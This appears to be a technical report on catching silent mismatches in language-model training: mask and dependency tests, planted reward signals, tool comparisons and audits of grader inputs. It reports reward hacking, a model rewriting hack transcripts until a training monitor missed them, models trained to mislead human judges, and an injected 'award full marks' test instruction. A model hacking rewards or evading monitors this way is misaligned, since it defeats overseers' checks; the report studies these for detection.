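Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) found this effect in several model families and sizes when they removed single attention heads. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Sometimes it more than made up for the removed head, so removing a useful head improved the result. Therefore, no fixed correction factor can recover a head's true role from an ablation.

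Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation. For example, suppose the residual stream has a component of 6 towards the correct answer, 2 of it from the head, and a component of 8 at right angles. Its length is 10, so normalising it to length 1 leaves 0.6 towards the answer. Without the head, the components are 4 and 8 and the length is 8.94, which leaves 0.447. If the divisor had stayed at 10, the result would have been 0.4. The normalisation therefore restores nearly a quarter of the loss without any other layer changing what it does.

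Rushing and Nanda also trace some of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally suppress the head's contribution and suppress less once the head is removed. *The Hydra Effect* similarly describes late feed-forward layers that lower the score of the leading answer. These layers lower the score less when an ablation has already reduced it.

A team that removes a head to test whether it contributes to deceptive answers could therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that it doesn't. The team can measure the head's direct effect by removing it while holding the later layers and the final divisor at their original values, then compare the result with the full ablation. A large gap would suggest self-repair.

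## Tests that catch a mismatch before training

Developers can find many of these faults before the main run with one batch of data, a small copy of the model or a short calculation on paper. The seven tests below roughly follow the order of a training step, from the text to the weight update, because a fault at an early stage makes the results of later tests hard to interpret. Each test should call the code that the real run will use, since a simplified copy might not contain the fault.

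### Print the supervised tokens as text

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says the right place to inspect training data is immediately before it enters the model. For a language model, a developer can decode a few examples from a real batch back into text and mark the supervised tokens, which are the ones that count towards the loss. Many decoders have an option that hides special tokens. It has to be off, or the end-of-sequence token will be missing from the printout whether or not it is supervised.

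For the France example, the results would be:

| Loss mask | Tokens in the loss | Count | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Paris, full stop, end-of-sequence | 3 | 0.34 |
| Prompt left in | capital, Paris, full stop, end-of-sequence | 4 | 1.41 |
| Stop token lost | Paris, full stop | 2 | 0.46 |

The test passes if the printout contains only the assistant's replies and their closing tokens. A developer can get the expected token count by tokenising the replies separately and adding one closing token for each. As a second check, the starting loss should equal the average that the developer calculates from the model's probabilities for the tokens in the correct row.

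*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, recommends a line of code that stops the run if the mask selects no tokens. An upper limit on the number of selected tokens is just as useful, because a mask that selects too many trains the model on system prompts, tool results and web-page code. The sample should include a conversation with several turns, the longest example in the dataset and a short reply batched with a long one, since truncation and padding faults affect only some examples. In reinforcement learning, the printout should also show each token's advantage, which should be zero or masked for any text the model did not write.

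Training text can look sensible when printed and still be in the wrong format for the model. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) describes a clinical fine-tuning job in which the code used a generic chat layout instead of the one the base model had learned. This put the run 5.8% above the reference, while every training metric looked healthy. Developers can catch this mismatch by printing the token numbers used in training and comparing them with those the deployed model will receive for the same conversation.

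### Run a dependency test

A dependency test shows which inputs each output responds to. Karpathy's version replaces the loss with something trivial, such as the sum of one example's outputs, and backpropagates to the input. The gradient should be non-zero only at inputs that the output is allowed to use. Token numbers are whole numbers and have no gradient, so for a language model the test uses the embedding vectors:

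```
switch off dropout
E = embedding vectors of the T tokens      # track gradients
scores = model(E)                          # one row per position
w = random vector, as long as one row of scores

for r in 1..T:
    G = gradient of (w · scores[r]) with respect to E
    for c in 1..T:
        D[r, c] = length of G[c]

check that D[r, c] = 0 wherever c > r
check that D[r, c] > 0 wherever c <= r
```

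The random vector comes from *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), an open-source library of checks for PyTorch models. A plain sum of the outputs fails if they are probabilities, because they always add up to one. The gradient with respect to the input is then zero everywhere, so the model seems to ignore its input.

A toy model is enough to run the test by hand on the France example. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number, and the model has two layers that each replace a position's value with the average of all the values it can read. The test gives:

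| Output at | France | capital | Paris | . | end-of-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, France | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, capital | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, Paris | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, full stop | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 5, end-of-sequence | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The test passes because every entry above the diagonal is exactly zero and every other entry is positive. Without the causal mask, the entries above the diagonal would also be positive.

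Suppose a developer tries to hide "Paris" from the last position by blocking position 5 from reading position 3 in both layers. The last row becomes 0.50, 0.25, 0.06, 0.13 and 0.06. The value under "Paris" should be zero, but it is 0.06 because "Paris" still reaches position 5 through position 4. If the developer instead blocks position 3 from reading position 5, the table doesn't change.

When the code packs several texts into one sequence, the correct pattern is a separate triangle for each text, with zeros everywhere else.

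The test can also check the one-place shift if it starts from a loss term instead of an output. The loss on "Paris" should have a nonzero gradient only at "France" and "capital". A nonzero gradient at "Paris" itself means the model can read the token it has to predict, an off-by-one bug that Karpathy lists among common silent failures.

A zero in the table does not prove independence. A stop-gradient blocks the backward path but not the forward one, so the output can still depend on the input. A new model may also have layers whose weights start at zero, which keeps an input from affecting the output until the first update. Gwardys ran into such false alarms on real models, so torchtest2 repeats the check after one optimiser step.

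### Change a token that should not matter

Replacing a token tests the forward path directly. On the France example, a developer could make these changes one at a time:

| Change | Should stay the same | Should change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the full stop with an exclamation mark | outputs at positions 1 to 3 | outputs at positions 4 and 5 |
| Pad on the left, then replace the filler with ordinary words that the code still treats as padding | outputs at all real tokens, loss | nothing that the loss uses |
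| Change the label for "capital" but not the input | loss | nothing |
| Change "capital" in the input | output at position 1 | outputs at positions 2 to 5, loss |
| Put the text in a batch with a longer one | outputs at all real tokens | nothing that the loss uses |

The third and fourth changes confirm that the loss mask removes the label but leaves the word in the input. The changes that should have an effect also guard against a test that passes only because it isn't connected to the model.

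A reward model or a probe should give an input the same final score when the padding moves to the other side or the batch changes. Checking this tests whether the code reads the correct position.

Gwardys found a bug this way in GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library. The model's output for an image changed depending on which other images were in the batch. The difference was up to 0.01, compared with an average output size of 0.21. For another image model, it was at most 0.0000001. GCViT's code splits each image into windows and gives every window a summary of its image. For two images, it put the summaries in the order 1, 2, 1, 2 but the windows in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, so some windows got the summary of the wrong image. Neither the loss nor the accuracy would have shown this. Karpathy notes that models with mixed-up batches typically still train reasonably well, because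 they learn to ignore the other examples.

The library also found three Hugging Face text models, YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant, whose outputs did not depend on the attention mask, so padding changed their predictions. A fourth, FNet, ignores the mask by design.

A test that checks whether outputs stay the same can't always require them to be identical. In one healthy model, outputs shifted by 0.00017 of their typical size when a neighbouring image changed, because the graphics chip used low-precision arithmetic. The difference disappeared at higher precision. Repeating a suspicious test at higher precision helps to distinguish rounding from a leak.

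### Overfit one batch

This test trains the model on a handful of examples until it has memorised them. Karpathy suggests as few as two, and treats a failure to reach the lowest achievable loss as proof of a bug. The lowest achievable loss can be above zero. If two examples have the same prompt but replies that start with different words, the best the model can do is give each word a probability of 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.69 on that token.

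The developer should then give the model only the prompt and let it write. In the France example, it should write "Paris", a full stop and the end-of-sequence token. If it keeps writing after the full stop, the mask has probably dropped the end-of-sequence token.

Overfitting one batch is common advice, but it exposes only certain faults. Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into 103 healthy models and compared this test with torchtest2. A detection counted only if the test failed on the faulty model and passed on the healthy one:

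| Inserted bug | Overfitting one batch | torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are not valid numbers | 98% | 96% |
| Learning rate is zero | 89% | 96% |
| Optimiser lacks the last layer's weights | 5% | 96% |
| Model never uses one of its layers | 0% | 96% |
| Model ignores the attention mask | 0% | 93% |
| Training changes a layer that should stay fixed | 0% | 89% |
| Examples in a batch mix | 0% | 65% |
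| All 17 kinds | 24% | 78% |

Most of these bugs leave enough of the model working for it to memorise a few examples. For the same reason, a model can overfit perfectly to the wrong tokens.

### Plant a known signal

The next test replaces the real reward with one whose effect is easy to recognise. Suppose a response earns one point if its final output contains "marmalade" and zero otherwise. After a short run on a small model, the word should be much more common in outputs and no more common anywhere else. The first experiments on feedback spillover, which penalised the word "detector", were in effect this kind of test.

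| Where "marmalade" becomes more common | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Output only | pass |
| Output and chain of thought | feedback spillover, or a grader that receives the reasoning |
| Output, even for prompts outside the training set | the model has learned a general habit |
| Nowhere | the reward never reaches the right tokens, or the word is too rare to start with |

Reinforcement learning can only reward a word that the model sometimes writes. The prompt could therefore ask for a reply that uses one word from a list of fifty, so that "marmalade" would appear in roughly 2% of responses at the start of training. With 64 responses per update, about 73% of updates would include at least one response with the word.

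How often a model writes an odd word, such as "marmalade", is a better test of the reward than a benchmark score. Random rewards have raised some models' scores on mathematics tests by bringing out abilities the models already had, but a model has no existing tendency to write "marmalade" that a faulty reward could bring out. As a control, the developer can give the same number of points to responses at random and confirm that the word does not become more common on average.

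A variation of this test checks the grader without any training. The developer inserts the word into the chain of thought of a saved response, leaves the output unchanged, and sends the response through the real grading code. The reward should be zero. If the grader is a language model, the inserted text could be an instruction to award full marks. The test has to cover every training environment, because a fault like the one in Claude Mythos Preview's training may affect only some kinds of task.

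To test a loss mask, the developer can add one nonsense word to the end of every user message and a different one to the end of every reply, then do a short fine-tuning run. If the mask works, the model should learn to end replies with the second word, and the probability of the first word at the end of a user message should change little.

Planted signals test where a reward goes more reliably than they test how strong it is. In the DeepSpeed-Chat example, the late reward made the advantages only slightly too small, so the model would have learned the word almost as quickly as with a correctly placed reward. A short run can also miss spillover that builds up slowly or affects only rare remarks.

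### Compare log-probabilities between two implementations

Two programs that load the same weights should give each token almost the same probability. Before the first update, the developer sends the same token IDs through the training engine and the inference engine, then compares the log-probabilities token by token, checking the largest difference as well as the average. Including a saved and reloaded copy of the model in the comparison takes almost no extra work. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes a TensorFlow bug that cut a model's accuracy from 100% to 50% when the user saved and reloaded the model.

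The same comparison works for probes. The vector that the monitoring code reads should match the one the training code recorded for the same text, so an off-by-one layer number would show up immediately as a mismatch.

Rounding makes it hard to decide how large a difference is too large. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by running a trusted program twice, changing the inputs in the second run by about the size of one rounding error. The resulting differences show how far rounding alone can move each internal value.

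TTrace checks software that splits a model across many chips by comparing it with a simple version that runs on one. Both versions start with the same weights and data, and TTrace compares the values going into and out of each part of the model, in the forward and backward passes. If it finds a discrepancy, it can feed identical inputs to each part separately, so that an error in an early layer doesn't make all the later ones look faulty.

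In one bug, the code looked up the wrong embeddings when it split the vocabulary between chips. The loss curve stayed close to the correct one, differing by 3% only after about 4,000 steps. Finding the bug from the loss curve took 6 hours and 40 minutes, while TTrace needed one step and 54 seconds. In the cases the researchers plotted, errors from bugs were around 100 times the rounding unit, while ordinary rounding errors were about the size of the unit. TTrace detected all 11 known bugs they reproduced in Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, and found three new ones.

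A second full implementation can reveal even more. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* reports faults that the developers missed while working with a single implementation. Unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time, caught only the two faults confined to a single operation. One apparent training failure, a flat curve on held-out text, came from a fault in the evaluation code.

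A mismatch between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reports of silent errors in the inference engines vLLM and SGLang. About a quarter of the root causes were in the model's definition or configuration, including its chat template, and another 19% were purely numerical.

PyTorch's compiler rewrites a model's operations to make them faster, but it can also introduce errors. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found that 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority bug reports over a year were about wrong outputs from compiled models. One such bug stopped an OLMo language model from converging. Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the paper's benchmark, so developers should compare the compiled and uncompiled versions of their own model.

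Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence that they are correct than disagreement is that one has a bug. The implementations in *Cross-Stack Validation* all read the same configuration file and training text, so a mistake in either would have affected them all. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* reports 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 96% of which did not show up as a difference between the CPU and GPU results. Nearly three-quarters of them had been in the library for over three years.

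### Check a penalty on a case solvable by hand

A penalty's code can run without errors and still produce the wrong gradient, so the developer needs to test it on a case with a known answer. For the KL penalty, the model with two responses, A and B, works well. The developer passes both responses to the real loss function, weights each gradient by the model's probability of that response, and adds the results. The total should equal the intended gradient, which is 0.222 for the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 for A. Code that differentiates $K_1$ or $K_3$ will fail this test.

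The choice of probabilities matters because if both models give A a probability of 0.5, the intended gradient and all three estimators' gradients are zero, so every version passes. The two models also match at the start of most real runs. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the error in the $K_3$ gradient is far too large to mistake for rounding.

An automatic gradient check won't find this fault. It changes a weight slightly and checks that the loss changes by the amount the gradient implies. A $K_3$ loss on fixed samples passes because the gradient is correct for the loss the code computes. To find the fault, the developer has to calculate the exact divergence at two nearby values of a weight and compare the change with the one the code's gradient implies.

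Advantages have an equally simple test. Set every value prediction to zero, $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.5, then give the France response a single reward of 1 at its last token:

| Position of the reward | Paris | . | end-of-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One position late | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The low $\lambda$ turns an error of a few per cent into a factor of two. At $\lambda=1$ both rows would contain only ones, so the test would miss the fault.

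A developer can test a penalty on the size of a weight matrix or internal vector by multiplying the penalised quantity by 0.1 and running the model again. If the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value while the outputs stay the same, training can lower the penalty just by rescaling. With a sparse autoencoder, the developer should also multiply the decoder's vectors by 10, because rescaling preserves the outputs only when both changes are made.

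### How well automated tools do

Automated tools check for some of these faults, so developers don't have to think of each one themselves. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) describes an early example, which checks properties of a training program before, during and after training.

TrainCheck, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present in *Training with Confidence*, records what happens inside training programs that work. From these records it infers invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training, and when each rule applies. One rule is that an optimiser step has to change the model's weights. TrainCheck checks a new program against the rules as it runs, so a trial of a few steps can reveal a fault before the main run.

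The main example in the TrainCheck paper is BLOOM-176B, a large language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022. Each graphics chip held its own copy of certain normalisation weights, and the copies should have stayed identical. A bug limited the size of the gradients on only the first chip, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after 10 days, while investigating something else. TrainCheck inferred from a run on two chips that the copies should match. It then detected a reproduction of the bug one step after the faulty code first took effect.

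TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real errors, all within one training step of the cause. Detectors based on the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a run that ended early because the code had miscounted its steps, and a fault in the code that saves the model. It also found six new bugs.

False alarms are manageable but not rare. When the rules were learned from five or six example programs, fewer than 2% of them raised a false alarm on healthy programs. But there can be thousands of rules, and in one case 48 of the 100 violations were irrelevant. Of these, 26 were for not using a particular function that the model's design doesn't include.

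TrainCheck's rules also depend on the example programs it learns from. It could not learn the rule for detecting one fault in mixture-of-experts training from a random selection of tutorials, because only one of the 15 available tutorials trained such a model. Similarly, there may be no correct run of a new safety objective to learn from. If the example programs contain the same mistake as the program being checked, TrainCheck could learn the mistake as a rule.

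torchtest2 needs no example runs. It applies up to 18 checks to a model and one batch, and typically takes a second. To avoid judging the library only on models he had used to improve it, Gwardys froze a version and tested it on 191 models from unfamiliar families. It detected 78% of the inserted bugs. A monitor that watched 100 training steps caught 48%, the checks from an older library 40%, and overfitting one batch 22%. About 6% of the healthy models failed a check, in some cases for good reason.

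The results on real bugs are much less encouraging. Gwardys judged that a tool that tests the model before training could catch only three of the 18 errors that TrainCheck's developers released publicly. He reproduced two of them, and torchtest2 flagged both. In a separate collection of Stack Overflow bugs, such a tool could catch three of the nine silent ones, and torchtest2 flagged all three.

### Why most faults lie outside the model's code

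A model tester examines what the model does with a finished batch, so it can't detect that the labels came from the wrong speaker. It also can't check what the training loop does with the loss, how several chips combine their gradients, or whether the compiler and hardware carry out the operations correctly. The 15 errors that torchtest2 couldn't detect included data lost in transfers between chips, a training loop that never cleared its old gradients, and data loaders that all used the same random seed.

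Jiang and colleagues also studied 88 silent errors from bug reports, forums and industrial accounts. Users' own code and the training framework each caused 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware each caused 12%, the compiler caused 8%, and other factors caused the rest. Faults can therefore start in many places outside the model, though the exact share that did is unclear because user code can include the model.

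Most of the mismatches in language-model training also arise outside the model's code, in parts of the surrounding program such as the chat template, loss mask, grader, advantage calculation and KL penalty. Feedback spillover and penalties that rescaling makes ineffective can occur without a coding error, so a tool that looks for broken code won't detect them.

Even a tool that can observe a fault needs a definition of the correct result to recognize it. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* sorts silent library bugs into nine types and finds a complete general test of correctness for only one, wrong gradients. The tests above avoid this problem because the developer supplies the correct result in advance, as a token count, a triangle of zeros or a number calculated by hand.

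AI agents may take over some of this work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes SilentTrain Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent receives a complete code repository with one silent training bug. The agent has to reproduce the bug, fix it and run a command that exercises the affected behaviour. A hidden test then checks the fix, so the agent can't pass with an explanation alone.

### Which test finds which fault

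| Test | Faults it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Print and count supervised tokens | user text in the loss, empty masks, lost stop tokens, truncated replies | a plausible chat layout that differs from the one used in deployment |
| Dependency test | missing or leaky attention masks, packed texts that mix, a missing shift | forward paths behind a stop-gradient, wrong labels |
| Change a token | padding that affects results, ignored attention masks, mixed batches, scores read at the wrong position | leaks that the chosen tokens don't trigger |
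| Overfit one batch, then generate | missing gradients, a learning rate of zero, lost stop tokens | most faults that still let the model memorise, including training on the wrong tokens |
| Plant a known signal | lost rewards, graders that receive the reasoning, strong feedback spillover | small errors in strength, slow or rare spillover |
| Compare log-probabilities | differences between engines, wrongly loaded weights, compiler bugs | mistakes that both programs share |
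| Compare a penalty with a hand calculation | wrong KL gradients, late rewards, penalties that rescaling defeats | interactions that appear only in the full model |
| TrainCheck | optimiser, framework and multi-chip faults that break a learned rule | objectives with no correct example, faults inside compiled code |
| torchtest2 | disconnected layers, ignored inputs, mixed batches | faults in the data, training loop, framework or hardware |

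## Finding a mismatch in a run that looks healthy

Once a large run has started, developers can rarely stop it to test one piece of code at a time. But they still have the episodes, the rewards, saved versions of the model and, if the software kept them, the exact inputs to each grader. The training curves are the weakest part of this evidence. Wen and colleagues found 32 silent problems. They first detected 29 of them by comparing separate parts of training with a trusted reference, two by reading the code, and only one by checking whole training runs.

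Some faults appear only when training resumes after an interruption. Wen and colleagues found five such faults, all silent. In one, the optimiser for GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count, and the loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%, so comparing the resumed run with an uninterrupted one revealed a fault that was not visible in the resumed run's loss curve alone.

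### Reading what the grader received

The most direct way to audit a reward is to read the exact input that the reward code or reward model received in randomly chosen episodes. A saved transcript is less reliable because it may show the chain of thought in a separate field even if the grader received everything as one string. Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, argues that reading 100 such inputs would probably have caught the fault that exposed the chain of thought to the grader in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's episodes.

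If a share $p$ of episodes is faulty, the chance that $n$ random samples include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance, $n$ has to be about $3/p$. Applied to the known cases of exposed reasoning, this gives:

| Share of episodes affected | Case | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Claude Mythos Preview | 99.98% | about 36 |
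| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | about 78% | about 198 |
| 0.01% | upper limit for the smaller fault in Claude Opus 4.6 | about 1% | about 30,000 |

A clean sample of 100 therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only faults that affect more than about 3% of episodes.

The arithmetic also holds only if the reader recognises every faulty input they see. A reader who overlooks half of them has only a 53% chance of catching the 1.5% fault with 100 samples. Redwood's estimate is for a reader who has been clearly told to look for exposed reasoning. Without that instruction, a reader could see the chain of thought in a grader's input and assume it belonged there.

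### Faults that cluster

The fault in Mythos Preview affected only three kinds of task. This makes it easier to miss if the auditor picks a few environments (the training tasks with their graders) and reads several episodes from each, but not if the auditor samples at random from all episodes. In a run with 1,000 equally common environments, 80 of them faulty, reading ten episodes from each of ten environments gives only a 57% chance of finding the fault, because the 100 episodes amount to ten independent draws.

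When faults cluster within environments, this helps an auditor who reads one episode from each environment. If a fault affects every episode in one of 1,000 environments, the auditor is certain to read an affected episode, whereas random sampling would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance.

Faults can also cluster in time. The smaller fault in Opus 4.6 occurred mostly near the end of training. If a run of a million episodes has 100 faulty ones, all among the last 10,000, a random sample of 100 from the whole run has a 1% chance of including one. A sample of 100 from the last 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Redwood suggests directing some of the audit at influential parts of training, such as the end. A sample from the whole run is still necessary because a late sample would miss a fault that developers had already fixed.

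An audit before the first full run may miss environments that developers add later, but it can still protect the next model. An audit of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, for example, might have prevented the fault in Mythos Preview. Redwood guesses that noticing the problem in those models would have taken a few person-hours, and setting up a fairly reliable check for new environments a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation, but even several times that effort would be small for a frontier training run.

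### Changing only the reasoning

Reading an input shows what the grader received but not whether it affected the score. Redwood proposes a test that can run automatically on many episodes. A developer changes the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the episode alone and checks whether the reward changes. In practice, this could work as follows:

1. Score each episode twice without changes, to measure the grader's normal noise.
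2. Change the chain of thought but keep the prompt, actions and output.
3. Score the changed episode with the same reward code.
4. Compare the difference in reward with the difference between the two unchanged scores.

If the reward code always gives the same score to the same episode, any difference shows that the reasoning affects it. A language-model grader may vary from one call to the next. If its scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on repeated scoring, the smallest average change that $n$ episodes would reveal about 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

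$$\delta\approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ on a ten-point scale and 1,000 episodes, this is about 0.06 points. If the altered reasoning raises some scores and lowers others, the changes can cancel out in the average, so the developer should also check whether the individual differences are larger than normal.

The type of change also matters. A grader that penalizes only admissions of cheating may not react to a harmless paraphrase, so some of the altered versions should contain the remarks developers most want to keep visible. Deleting the reasoning altogether is riskier, because the reward could change just from the episode no longer having the expected format.

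This test can't detect very weak effects. In its review of OpenAI's case, Redwood considered an influence of one ten-thousandth of the reward's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 2 points, the effect is 0.0002 points, and by the formula, detecting it would take about 98 million episodes. Reading the grader's input takes much less work in such a case because it reveals the exposure even if the scores hardly change.

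### Scanning every episode

An automated scan can cover far more episodes than a human reader can. Redwood Research thinks the system that found OpenAI's affected graders may reliably prevent this fault in the future. Its review doesn't explain how the system works or give a detection rate, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much a clean scan proves.

A simple scan could search each grader's input for long passages from the same episode's chain of thought. It would raise false alarms when the model repeats its reasoning in the answer, and it could miss reward code that reads the episode's data directly instead of receiving a text prompt.

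Developers can measure what a scanner misses by giving it known faults. Anthropic did this with a key component of its training monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by the model. The component detected about 90% of the reward hacks Anthropic tried often enough for them to count as a severe problem. The monitor did not reliably catch a model that completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

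Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make them harder to spot. No hack fell below the threshold for a severe problem after one attempt, but about 40% did when the model had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against this monitor. A separate review of environments before training found many faults, but Anthropic hasn't measured how many the review misses and knows that some got through.

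Plumbline, a system by Wen and colleagues, builds such a test into some of its checks. When a rounding tolerance could hide a fault, the check inserts that fault into a copy of its input and passes only if it detects the fault. If a comparison can't finish, Plumbline records the result as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

### When an intervention seems to have no effect

An experiment may find no effect only because the intervention never acted. For instance, a team could add a $K_1$ KL penalty to the loss, find no difference from a run without it, and conclude that KL penalties don't matter, even though the penalty's average gradient was zero. *What Broke & Why* describes an extreme case in which a loss mask selects no tokens, so the model learns nothing while the run continues with a plausible loss curve.

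An experiment therefore needs a check on the intervention itself, separate from the outcome under study:

| Intervention | Evidence that it acted |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen replies | the model gives those replies a higher probability than before |
| KL penalty | a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference |
| Blocking attention to a passage | changing the passage no longer changes later outputs |
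| Penalty on a phrase | otherwise identical episodes get a lower reward when they contain the phrase |
| Unlearning at one layer | the vectors for the unwanted topic have moved to their target |

An intervention can also have an effect that the measurement misses. A positive control checks for this with a case where the effect should definitely appear. For example, researchers studying whether accidental grading makes reasoning less monitorable could deliberately penalise frank reasoning and increase the penalty until the monitorability score falls. If the score never falls, even though the reasoning has plainly become less frank, it is not measuring what they need.

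In the experiments OpenAI reported, none of the amounts of deliberate grading changed the reasoning much. If one had, it would have shown how sensitive the measurements were and how far the affected models were from that amount of grading.

A report of a null result should also state the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of its responses and training halves that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 1,000 from each, they would expect an average of one mention before training and 0.5 after, so they would learn almost nothing from finding "no significant difference."

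More responses won't help if the main uncertainty comes from differences between training runs. With three runs per condition and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 2.3 points. The true figure is somewhat higher, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

### A misleading result traced to missing text

A positive result can also come from a silent mismatch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing people but not better at the task. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each output. One task was QuALITY, in which the model reads a long story, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice.

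In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran this work's published code and got the same pattern in training, with rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The supplied starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

This odd habit led Chandna and colleagues to inspect the code, much as strange predictions about the user led another researcher to a missing loss mask. The code cut the model's input to 482 tokens, although Llama 2 could read 4,096. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story. It scored an argument based only on the question and the two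 answers, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true.

They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both models and made some smaller changes, including chain-of-thought prompting. In a further run, they kept the other changes but put the missing-text faults back:

| Set-up | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
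| Llama 3.1 with full stories | 49% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 with the missing-text faults | not stated | little better than guessing |

The last two rows show that the missing text kept the model from learning to answer correctly. The results don't support Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing text was also the sole cause of the reward hacking. In the third set-up, accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, even though the text was still missing. The original decline must therefore have depended partly on the older model or its prompting, whose effects they did not test separately.

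The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the story from the reward model followed earlier work, in which human judges had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the paper never mentions the restriction. They did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the two reward models used for QuALITY. In the paper's programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun it. They accept that optimising for human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and dispute only whether these experiments show this in a realistic set-up.

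Inspecting a single input to the reward model would have shown that the story was missing, because the fault affected every episode.

### Who should look

Redwood suspects that Anthropic had no named owner for all its training environments. Such an owner could keep a new environment out of production until someone had reviewed its grader's inputs. Changes to shared software could also make it harder for any team to expose the reasoning by accident. Redwood expects such faults to become more likely as companies hand more development to AI systems, which it thinks mostly try to do well on whatever someone might check.

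Outside reviewers can improve a company's account even without access to its systems. Redwood struggled to evaluate the key claims in OpenAI's draft because the draft left out crucial information, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. But a reviewer who sees only a written account can't find a fault that the company's own search missed. To find such a fault, the reviewer would need a random sample of grader inputs, or permission to alter episodes and rescore them.

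### How well AI systems review code

AI systems can read far more code than people can, and several studies have measured how many errors they find. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 1,149 machine-learning papers with their code and compared the agents' findings with problems users reported. The agents could not run the code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether models could spot 92 real differences between papers and their code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) had one company's model review code written by another company's model, reading each piece eight times.

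| Study | Material | Best or main detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | problems reported by users | 25% exactly, 58% at least loosely | at most 3.5% |
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | differences between paper and code | 46.7% | 5% to 30% of claims, in a check of three models on 20 papers |
| Dong | general code that had passed its visible tests | 30.0% | 16.0% of correct code |
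| Dong | scientific code | 72.8% | 36.0% of correct code |

The low false-alarm rate in *ReproRepo* measures only how often an agent still reported a problem after someone had fixed it, not how often its findings were wrong in general. The agents were best at finding set-ups that silently differed from the paper. They were weaker on wrong numbers and late crashes, which often show up only when the code runs.

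About a quarter of the real differences in *SciCoQA* concerned the loss. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave the models only the code, detection fell by nearly half. Li and colleagues also found more exact matches when the agents had the paper. A reviewer looking for a silent mismatch also needs a description of what the objective is meant to do, since the code may be consistent with itself.

Dong's auditor caught only 10.7% of the defects in general code with one reading. Repeated readings caught more but also added false alarms. At the rates for eight readings, if 50 of 1,000 pieces of code were defective, the auditor would flag 15 of them along with 152 correct ones. Adding one sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of defective programs flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. Over four readings, a newer model, GPT-6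 Astra, had a detection rate 11.5 percentage points higher than the standard auditor's, with nearly the same false-alarm rate, so the results from older models in the other two studies may understate what current systems can do.

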